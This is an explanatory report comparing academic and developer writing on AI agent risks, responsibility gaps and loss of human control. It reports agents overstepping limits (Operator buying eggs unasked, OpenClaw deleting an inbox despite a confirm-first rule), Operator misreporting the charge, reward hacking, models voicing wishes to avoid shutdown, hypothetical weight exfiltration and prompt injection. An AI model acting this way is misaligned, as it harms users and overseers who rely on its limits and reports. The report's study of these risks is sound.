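# Risks of AI agents: academic and civil-society accounts compared with developers' guidance, 2023 to 2026

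## What AI agents are, and what it means to underplay a risk

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps, usually through software tools such as a web browser or an email account, with limited supervision. Since 2023, companies that develop agents have published guidance on using them safely, while academics, civil-society groups and regulators have written their own accounts of the risks. The two sets of documents overlap but differ in how much weight they give to the same dangers. The two dangers that stand out are that responsibility for an agent's actions may spread across so many parties that nobody is held accountable for a harm, and that people may lose the ability to direct or stop agents they have started. Whether developers underplayed these dangers depends partly on the purpose of each document and partly on what "underplay" means.

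### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Early in 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Fowler describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". A chatbot would have answered with a list of shops and prices, perhaps wrong ones, and Fowler would then have decided whether to buy anything.

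Operator had its own web browser and worked in a loop. It planned (look through grocery delivery sites), acted (search one of them), observed the result (eggs at $5.99, but a minimum order of $20) and planned again. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to another site, Instacart. Fowler had logged it in to grocery accounts with saved credit cards so that it could search.

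Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and $12.24 in delivery, service and bag charges. The total was $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. Fowler had never asked it to buy anything and could not find out why it did. A chatbot can misread a request just as badly, but it only displays an answer, and a person decides whether to act on it.

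The model inside an agent of this kind is much the same as the model inside a chatbot. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe the difference as "scaffolding", software that prompts the model, turns its output into clicks or code, and connects it to outside tools and services. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more directly it acts. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) had also treated agency this way in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. It therefore helps to ask how agentic a system each document describes, because a warning about software that runs a whole company does not contradict reassuring advice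 about a shopping assistant.

### The developer, the deployer, the user and third parties

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer builds and runs a product on it, and the user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. A third party is anyone affected by the agent who did not choose to use it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the roles in much the same way. One company can hold two of these roles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer of Operator, Fowler as a person harmed, and Instacart as an implicated system.

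Each of them could have prevented the purchase:

- As developer, OpenAI could have trained the model to tell a search from an order, and to ask when in doubt.
- As deployer, it could have put a lock on checkout pages in ordinary software, so that no order went through without a click from the user, whatever the model had concluded.
- Fowler could have deleted the saved cards, or stayed at the screen.
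- Instacart could have asked for the card's security code before it accepted the order.

These chances were not equal, because Fowler had not realised that logging in also gave Operator access to his cards, whereas OpenAI had a rule that Operator should get confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was working on stricter confirmation. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's later agent mode asks permission before buying and lets the user interrupt it at any time. Instacart, the third party here, is also a longstanding partner of OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced in December that they were extending their partnership to let users fill a basket and pay for it through Instacart without leaving ChatGPT.

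### Misuse, error and misalignment

An agent can cause harm through misuse, error or misalignment. Misuse is when a person directs or hijacks the agent to cause harm. Hijacking often works by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Error is when the agent fails or misunderstands, and misalignment is when it pursues aims its users did not intend.

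Any of these could have produced the $31.43 charge. It would be misuse if a seller had planted hidden text telling visiting agents to check out, and misalignment if training had rewarded the model for completed orders until it pursued them whatever the user asked for. Error is the most likely explanation on the known facts. The card statement would look the same in every case, but the remedies have little in common. For example, better defences against hidden text would not stop a model from misreading plain requests.

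Toner and colleagues point out that agents are also less likely to finish longer tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete fifty steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

A risk taxonomy sorts harms in this way, using an ordered list of kinds of harm and a rule for telling them apart. It lets people compare similar harms, notice kinds that nobody is working on, and match remedies to causes. The AI Incident Database uses one to classify the egg purchase as an unintentional harm caused by an AI system after deployment.

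The rule used to group risks affects what a reader finds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks by the remedy they need into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks". Structural risks are harms that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. They overlap with what other writers call systemic harm, which arises from many systems or decisions together and falls on groups or institutions. Loss of human control has no heading of its own because the paper puts the active, unintended kind under misalignment, so a reader who checks only the headings could wrongly conclude that the paper leaves it out.

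### Three levels of losing control

Loss of human control means that people can no longer direct or stop agents. It can happen to the user, the company running the agent, or society as a whole.

One case involving an individual user occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. Goldman (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent deleted everything without confirming first. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue as saying she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows the agent issuing one command after another while Yue asks what it is doing. The safeguard was human approval, a rule that the agent must get a person's consent before certain actions.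 But the rule existed only as an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

Yue was able to stop the agent by reaching the machine. A company loses control when it can no longer direct or halt agents running on its own systems, or cannot tell that it needs to. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a misaligned system enlists a malicious outsider to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A copy could then keep running elsewhere even if the company switched off the original.

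Society loses control if agents operate beyond the reach of companies, courts and governments, and regaining control is impossible or ruinously expensive. This could happen through a dramatic escape, or gradually, as people hand over so many decisions, each for sensible reasons, that taking them back becomes impractical. Evidence about one level of control is of little use in judging the others. A pause button in an app helps a user stop an agent that keeps buying things, but it doesn't show whether the company would notice ten thousand agents misbehaving at once.

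### Who answers for a harm

Responsibility is diffused when so many parties contribute to a harm that none is clearly answerable for it. Business ethicists call this the problem of "many hands". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to agents by listing what may influence a single action: the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model has generated, and input from tools, sensors and other agents.

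The egg purchase is an easy case, since one company held two of the roles and admitted the fault. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report a harder one in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts and wide access to computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. One agent wrecked its owner's email set-up at someone else's request. *Agents of Chaos* discusses but does not settle whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the programmers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted access, or the company whose training left the model open to this sort of pressure.

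Blame is even harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the delegating agent is nominally in charge but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while those agents act without the wider context. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite".

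The idea of a responsibility gap goes further, since it implies that there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, people hold manufacturers responsible for their machines because manufacturers can foresee and control what the machines do. A machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer. Society must then give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can directly control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

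A later version, which Chan and colleagues take from work by Goetze, attributes the gap to designers' distance from the outcomes of their systems. Goetze concludes, against Matthias, that designers must still answer for those outcomes, which seems the stronger position. In an example from the same paper, an employer may be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Similarly, a company that releases an agent knowing its behaviour is hard to predict can be held responsible for the release, even if it could not have foreseen the particular act. Some acts are also foreseeable, such as the unwanted purchases that OpenAI anticipated and wrote a rule against.

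Blame can also fall quickly on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Automatic braking that might have stopped the car was switched off. The driver had glanced down before the impact and was partly to blame, but the early coverage focused on her failure and overlooked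 Uber's.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The facts came out slowly, the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and blame went to the manufacturer. Crumple zones form more readily after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which an operator appeared able to step in.

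That description closely fits human approval. A person who must approve two hundred agent actions a day will soon approve them without reading, but will still be the one who approved them. Yue called the loss of her inbox a "rookie mistake", although the agent had ignored her explicit instruction. The parallel with the Uber driver is only partial, because Yue had more control: she chose the agent and gave it access.

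### Comparing documents fairly

A company's guide for customers and an academic paper would differ even if both were entirely candid. Most readers of the guide are deployers, who have to decide which tools to give an agent and when it should stop and ask. They want instructions they can carry out, and a chapter on unemployment wouldn't help them. Toner and colleagues, writing with policymakers in mind, cover job losses, users' growing dependence on agents, and collusion between agents, none of which a single customer could fix. Companies can also act in ways academics can't, by retraining a model, withdrawing a product or publishing their incident records. Naming a risk commits academics to little, because somebody else will have to deal with it.

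Shah and colleagues say they leave structural risks out of scope, partly because these are much harder for an AI developer to address and often call for new norms or institutions. That is a fair reason, but it leaves open who should address these risks. Outside writers also limit their scope. Toner and colleagues discuss technical means of controlling agents but set aside the question of who should exercise that control.

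A document underplays a risk when it gives the risk less attention than the document's purpose and its author's powers call for. Leaving a risk out is weak evidence of this by itself, but stronger evidence if the company could have reduced the risk. Giving customers a duty they cannot perform is also stronger evidence than an omission alone.

Judging whether a document underplays a risk requires a common measure. The one below was created for this report, and none of the documents compared uses it. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples of how a guide might treat the risk that an agent buys things without permission.

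| What the document does with a risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | The guide describes shopping features and never discusses unwanted purchases. |
| Mentions it | "Agents may sometimes take actions you did not intend." |
| Attaches a practice to it | The guide tells readers to require confirmation before any payment. |
| Also names who must act, and publishes evidence | The guide makes the deployer responsible for blocking unconfirmed payments, and reports how often the block failed in tests. |

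To reach the last step, a document must both name a party and give evidence. If it does only one, it stays at the step before. Companies often publish test results separately, in reports on a single model, so a guide's place on the scale should be read alongside the company's other disclosures. The scale also applies to outside accounts, many of which describe a danger at length without proposing what to do about it. The scale does not measure safety, and OpenAI had already given a practice for addressing unwanted purchases when Operator bought the eggs.

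## 2023: academics warn about increasingly agentic systems

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* appeared in February 2023, ten months before OpenAI's white paper on governing agents, which cites it. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly from the University of Cambridge, presented the paper that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They wrote it for the researchers who attend FAccT, who had documented algorithmic harms in areas such as health care, finance and policing.

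Much of that field's best-known work consists of audits, which researchers usually conduct after a system's release, when it may already have hurt people. Chan and colleagues wanted the field to anticipate harms. They accepted that hype about AI was a problem, but thought that understating what systems could do was also risky, since people don't prepare for harms they think impossible.

Chan and colleagues also wanted to correct the view that developers fully control what their systems do. With machine learning, developers supply an objective and a training method but don't specify how the system will meet the objective. Chan and colleagues treat the resulting harms as different from bugs, which are mistakes in the system, because an agentic system can cause harm by pursuing its objective effectively in a way nobody foresaw.

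### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. They compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. The table shows how the four characteristics apply to this example.

| Mark | What it measures | Search engine | System that writes the review |
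|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it | The user chooses the queries and the papers | The user names a topic |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | A person reads the results before anything follows | Its choice of papers goes straight into the document |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if its purpose were a measurable objective | It ranks pages for one query | It works towards a finished review, perhaps one that graders would score highly |
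| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or look far ahead | It handles each query more or less separately | One paper's bibliography affects what it reads next |

Because the second system would pick out the relevant papers itself, the user would not need to do so and, as Chan and colleagues add in brackets, would not be able to.

In their scheme, autonomy mostly means directness. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so they call it autonomous without calling it an agent. The four characteristics have no units or weights. Two systems that do the same job, as here, are easy to rank, but it is much harder to say whether a trading program is more agentic than a medical one.

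### Harms that build up slowly

Chan and colleagues pair systemic harms with delayed ones, which appear some time after their causes. Even low-stakes decisions can produce both. They give the example of rent-setting software, which, according to reporting from 2022, might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. RealPage, a Texas company, made the software. According to ProPublica's account of the case against the company, the software used non-public data shared among landlords to recommend what each should charge, and prosecutors said this let landlords compete less and raise prices. A tenant who saw one recommended rent could not have spotted the pattern.

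The rent-setting software is a good example of systemic harm but a weak example of agency. It recommended rents to landlords, so it scored low on directness, and the harm came from many landlords using the same software. The case shows that an algorithm can do widespread damage without being very agentic, but not how much worse a more agentic one would be.

Their other example, recommender systems, depends more closely on agency. These systems choose what people see on social media, and companies including YouTube, Meta and Spotify had begun to train some of them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward is based on long-term engagement, the system has an incentive to change what users like.

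Suppose someone watches two cookery videos a day. If a system showed them conspiracy videos instead, they would watch only one on the first day, but their tastes would shift and they would watch three a day from then on. A system scored on a single day's views should stick to cookery. Over ten days, cookery gets 20 views and conspiracy videos get 28 (one, then nine days of three), so a system scored over ten days does better by changing the viewer's tastes, even if nobody instructs it to manipulate anyone.

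Chan and colleagues cite research showing that this incentive exists, but that research does not show how much it affects real recommender systems. They acknowledge that measuring the effect on live platforms was an open problem, and they report mixed evidence on whether social media causes polarisation or poor mental health.

### Where power goes

Chan and colleagues also describe two forms of "collective disempowerment", in which communities lose the ability to decide together how to govern themselves. This is a loss of human control at the level of society.

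In one scenario, everyone loses power to algorithmic systems. A government might knowingly hand a function such as tax policy to an algorithm. The loss could also be gradual, as separate organisations delegate more of their work because it is cheaper or more effective, and none bears enough of the risk to stop. The systems would then be hard to steer. Writing down the right objective is difficult, and a system trained on the right objective may still behave differently in new surroundings. The people it affects will also want different things. Understanding one decision may reveal little about the long-term plan it belongs to. Chan and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that political authority is legitimate only if people can know the reasons for its decisions, because consent to a plan that nobody understands carries little moral weight.

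In the other form, power is concentrated among the developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors whom the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite". Members of this group move easily between one another's jobs. Agentic systems could strengthen the group because building them takes so much computing power and data that large companies have an advantage. The systems could also take over work that algorithms did not yet do, such as running a business or setting economic policy, which would give their owners more influence in those areas.

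The two outcomes could occur together, even though one leaves nobody in charge and the other leaves a few people in charge. A company's owners might gain a great deal of power over the public while understanding less and less of what their own systems were doing. But a remedy for one outcome could worsen the other. Restricting agents to a few trusted companies might make the agents easier to supervise, but it would concentrate power further.

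### Reward hacking and instrumental goals

Chan and colleagues describe two mechanisms that might produce harms that had no name yet. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score left the race course and drove in circles, collecting points without ever finishing. This is a case of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. More capable systems can make the problem worse because they are better at finding loopholes, and research that Chan and colleagues cite found that reward hacking can increase abruptly with model size or training time. Designers who know of the danger may still release a system if the harm will fall on other people.

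The second mechanism involves instrumental goals, which are useful as steps towards something else. Some, such as getting money or avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any purpose, so a system might pursue them although nobody told it to. The evidence in 2023 came from a study by Perez and colleagues, which found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or to try to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues treat this finding as a reason for caution but warn against overstating it, since expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

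### Whether talk of agency excuses people

Chan and colleagues expected the objection that calling a system an agent relieves people of responsibility. They insist that doing so "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system", and that economic incentives and company culture deserve scrutiny along with individual developers.

Daniel Leufer's website AI Myths takes the opposing view, that AI agency is a myth. It discusses a headline announcing that AI can now design cities. In fact, researchers had surveyed people about pictures of streets, then used software to edit the "ugly" ones to look more like the ones people preferred. Readers who know this are more likely than readers of the headline to ask who took the survey, and whether the tool would simply help to gentrify a city to the taste of young, white, middle-class respondents. According to the site, talk of agency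 hides both the choices people make in building a system and the labour of those who label its data or check its output.

Chan and colleagues say they strongly agree with these points but "reach the opposite conclusion". They argue that people who decide in advance that software cannot have agency won't recognise when they are giving up their own. Both sides want companies to answer for their products, but they disagree about whether it is more dangerous to overlook the people behind a system or to overestimate those people's control of it.

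Timaite and Castelle make a more fundamental criticism in *Agents without Agency* (2025). Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and that agency cannot be separated from being answerable for one's actions. On this view, it makes no sense to describe a model as having more or less agency. They criticise Chan and colleagues by name, and point out that companies benefit from such language because it can shift blame from a corporation to opaque software. Brookings, an American think tank, similarly objects to saying that a system "decided" something.

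The criticism of the word "agent" is stronger than the criticism of the idea behind it. Whether a person checks an action before it takes effect depends on how a system is set up, and it would matter just as much if Chan and colleagues had called their four characteristics "delegated discretion". Two experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether the word "agent" leads people to excuse companies.

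For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. A second group, told that the user had asked for the hacking, rated the user's blame at 87 and the system's at 47. When the story also included a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer and the system as causing the harm about equally, and their ratings of the user fell. People who mainly blame the AI may therefore still hold its developer responsible, which supports Chan and colleagues.

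But participants could give every party a high score, whereas a court dividing fault has only 100% to allocate. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to a harm. About 36% of those who passed a comprehension check assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. One participant assigned it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame.

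The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide it up again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants had each given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. They disposed of the AI's share in different ways:

- One added all of it to the deployer, making 55%.
- Another raised everyone roughly in proportion, so that the victim had 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%.
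- The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so that the company ended up with less blame than before.

In 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or user, which is wrong if the deployer should take on all of it. If dividing that share proportionally is acceptable, the allocation was wrong in 27% of those cases. Under American rules, a victim who bears more of the fault usually recovers less money, and in some states nothing.

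This partly supports the critics' worry, but neither experiment compared the word "agent" with the word "tool". Nguyen and colleagues also had no group that judged the cases without first being able to blame the machine, so some participants may have just changed their minds. Participants who thought everyday AI systems were more able to plan or feel were barely more inclined to blame the AI in these cases. That link should have been stronger if humanlike descriptions were the main reason people blame machines.

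### Testing the employer analogy

Chan and colleagues take part of their account of agency from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different incentives and information and decides how to do it. In their account, people are the principals and AI systems are the agents. They use the example of an employer liable for negligent hiring to show that principals can be responsible on behalf of their agents.

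This works as a reply to the objection. A human employee has more agency than any software had in 2023, yet employers are still responsible for some of what employees do, so an agent's freedom to choose does not by itself cancel the responsibility of whoever delegated the task. The claim that agency shifts no responsibility at all needs more support, because an employee who does wrong normally takes some of the blame. That claim depends on the further premise that software cannot bear responsibility, which is reasonable and matches current law but does not come from the analogy.

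Negligent hiring is also a poor example of vicarious liability, in which an employer answers for an employee's wrong however carefully it chose the employee. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a shop manager who hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries, and the driver then assaults customers in their homes. The manager is liable for his or her own bad choice. A company that tested an agent thoroughly before using it has not "hired" negligently, even if the agent then does something appalling. The paper's example does not cover this case, where the risk that nobody will be held responsible is greatest.

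In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together under vicarious liability. A court could treat an AI agent's share of the fault in the same way, but vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by the employee, and software cannot legally commit one. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) therefore uses the law of agency as a model for a new rule, under which those who design, deploy and supervise agents would be liable in comparable circumstances. Desai and Riedl are warier in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), where they expect companies to try harder to limit their liability for software as people attribute more independence to it.

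The analogy also does not identify the employer. An ordinary employer chooses its staff, instructs them and profits from their work. With an AI agent, the developer, the deployer and the user share these roles. If the user counts as the employer, Geoffrey Fowler was responsible for the eggs that Operator bought without his permission. The analogy establishes that some person or company must answer for an agent's actions, but it does not solve the problem of many hands.

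California has since written the general principle into law. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts, a law firm, dates the rule from 1 January 2026 and notes that some developers had tried this defence, so the critics were right that companies would try to shift blame onto their software. The statute takes the same position as Chan and colleagues, that systems vary in autonomy but autonomy is no excuse. Defendants may still bring evidence about foreseeability. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI did, which is the problem that the term "responsibility gap" describes.

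### Whether the danger was small, or inevitable

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers could make appreciable progress towards more agentic systems without a breakthrough. Researchers had found fairly regular relationships between performance and the amount of computing power and data used in training, including for reinforcement learning, so larger training runs would probably yield more agentic systems. Some readers doubted that the subject was urgent, because AI researchers had been too optimistic before and language models were poor at planning. Chan and colleagues acknowledged the obstacles and said they were not predicting systems significantly more agentic than those already in development.

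A related objection was that unreliable systems would put buyers off. Chan and colleagues thought this barrier was weak compared with the incentives to build more agentic systems. Such systems save labour, armed forces fear falling behind their rivals, and researchers want prestige. Companies had also kept releasing algorithms that failed, often at the expense of people who were already disadvantaged. Systems might also become more agentic unintentionally, as a by-product of general improvements.

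Critics could use this list of pressures to make the opposite charge, that Chan and colleagues treat progress as inevitable and so relieve developers of responsibility for it. Chan and colleagues reply that a person can campaign to ban a technology while also working to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They concede that working to limit the damage may make the technology seem more inevitable, and recommend careful wording. Their proposals are a better defence, because some of them would be pointless if nobody could slow development down.

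### The proposed ceiling on agency

Chan and colleagues propose that researchers study a system in small trials and simulations before its release, though finding no harm there would not prove it safe. Researchers could also document what a system appears to be optimising for and develop ways of measuring agency. Governments could track and limit the computing power used in training, though this would sacrifice some privacy, or require approval before release, as the United States does for medicines. Chan and colleagues also want more democratic control over the data that developers use.

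Their most distinctive suggestion is that society agree on a threshold of agency above which systems could be forbidden in certain consequential sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. This is appealing because a regulator could act on the features that make harms hard to predict, without having to predict each harm in advance.

However, a limit on agency would require a way to measure it, and the four characteristics are not yet enough for that. A regulator would have to decide how to weigh long-term planning against a human check on every action. Companies would have a reason to lower their scores by adding a nominal check, such as an employee who approves everything. A limit would also not prevent every harm the paper lists. The rent-setting software might well have passed, because it only gave recommendations. Chan and colleagues do not say who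 should set the limit or where. On the scale for judging documents, they link the risk to a practice but do not name who must carry it out.

### How the expectations fared

The rent-setting case developed much as the paper suggested. Federal prosecutors sued RealPage, and in November 2025 the two sides announced a settlement. According to ProPublica, the company agreed to stop offering software that uses competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. The U.S. Department of Justice also required it to accept a court-appointed monitor and to cooperate in the case against property managers who had used the software. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest American landlord agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action and $7 million to settle with nine states. It also reported new laws against rent-setting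 software in California and New York. A judge approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026).

The settlement included no admission and does not prove how much the software raised rents. More than three years passed between the first reporting and the judge's approval, which shows how slowly accountability can follow a harm spread over many small decisions. The case also shows that authorities can pursue both the maker of a system and its users. The federal remedy addressed data sharing, not how agentic the software was.

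Chan and colleagues were also right that companies would keep releasing more agentic systems. They mentioned a product in development that was supposed to buy things online from a single command. By early 2025 Operator could do this, though it sometimes made purchases users had not asked for. Timaite and Castelle predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because it would seem strange for users to blame an agent for its failures, but a third of the mock jurors did not find this strange.

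The paper was too pessimistic about regulation in 2023, when it described no clear possibility of rules for agentic systems in the near future. Besides California's statute, Nguyen and colleagues list a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. They also list European rules that impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for AI products released from 9 December 2026. These laws determine who pays after a harm but don't limit how agentic a system can be, and California's applies at any level of autonomy.

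The claims about power are harder to test. The rent case involved a company gaining influence over a market, but a court could still order it to stop, so the case doesn't show that society has lost control. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, but these incidents don't settle whether agents seek power as a step towards other goals. An agent might break in because it was exploiting a loophole in its task, had misunderstood its limits, or was seeking access for some later purpose. Only the last explanation would support Chan and colleagues' fears about instrumental goals.

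## December 2023: OpenAI's white paper on governing agents

When Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues released *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, agents were still mostly a prospect. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. The white paper urged companies, users and governments to agree on good practice as agents developed, and OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the subject. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices and concede weaknesses in each.

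### Four components and three parties

Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject.
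- Environmental complexity covers the range of settings, tools and timescales the system can handle. An expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a program that follows fixed rules.
- Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little supervision. A car that drives itself in some conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

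These components mostly measure what a system can do well, whereas Chan and colleagues also counted how directly a system affects the world, competently or not. An agent that acts alone and often makes mistakes would score low on independent execution, which requires reliability, even though it may be more dangerous than a reliable agent.

Besides the three main parties (developer, deployer and user), Shavit and colleagues discuss third parties and the compute provider, the company that operates the chips an agent runs on. Several companies can share one role. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model, and both OpenAI and the company that builds the app are deployers. They leave open how companies that share a role should divide its duties, so the problem of many hands can recur within a role. They also say the scheme does not fix who is responsible. For example,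 a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more responsibility than a member of the public who uses one sold as a consumer app.

### The cheesecake and the plane ticket

In the white paper's main example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following the user's wishes. The deployer could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system make purchases, and the airline could have required a person's consent to the sale.

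Each of them can therefore blame another. The developer might say that the deployer chose to connect the model to a payment tool. The deployer might answer that the model made the mistake and that the user had authorised purchases. The user might say that the companies offered the assistant for shopping, and the airline might say that it received a valid payment. Each reply is partly true, and a party that expects to pass on the blame has less reason to prevent the next mistake. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) called this "diffusion of responsibility". He also described a recent case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, but the judge rejected this.

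Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree in advance on what each party should do, so that after a harm people could ask who had fallen short. If deployers were expected to confirm every large purchase, a deployer whose agent bought a plane ticket without confirmation would be responsible for that purchase. Regulators, insurers and courts could all use the same baseline.

Shavit and colleagues want at least one "human entity", which can be a company, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. But looking for the party that fell short would find nobody if everyone had followed the agreed practices and the agent still found a way to get the ticket. They mention other scholars' proposals, such as legal personhood for agents combined with compulsory insurance, but say they do not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. The principle is also limited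 to direct harms, which include a plane ticket but probably not a rise in rents that results from thousands of separate recommendations.

### Testing, and why long tasks often fail

The first practice Shavit and colleagues propose is for the deployer or the user to test whether an agent suits its task. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, separately tested how well it gathered information, calculated and reasoned. Shavit and colleagues concede that an agent may pass such tests and still fail to chain the steps together. Agents can also encounter many rare situations that nobody thought to test, a problem that has slowed the introduction of self-driving cars.

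*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also says that rare errors "could compound" over a long task, but gives no figures. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is the chance of getting each step right raised to the power *n*.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
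| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that seems excellent in a short demonstration may therefore fail most long jobs. To complete a 100-step job nine times out of ten, an agent would need to make about a tenth as many errors as one that is 99% reliable at each step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar model fitted test results on software and research tasks fairly well. The model assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord now thinks the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

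*Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that results from many different tasks cannot settle the question. If half the tasks carry a 5% risk of failure at each step and the other half 0.1%, the average risk starts at about 2.6%. After fifty steps, most of the harder tasks have failed, and the average risk among those still running is about 0.5%, even though the risk within each task has not changed.

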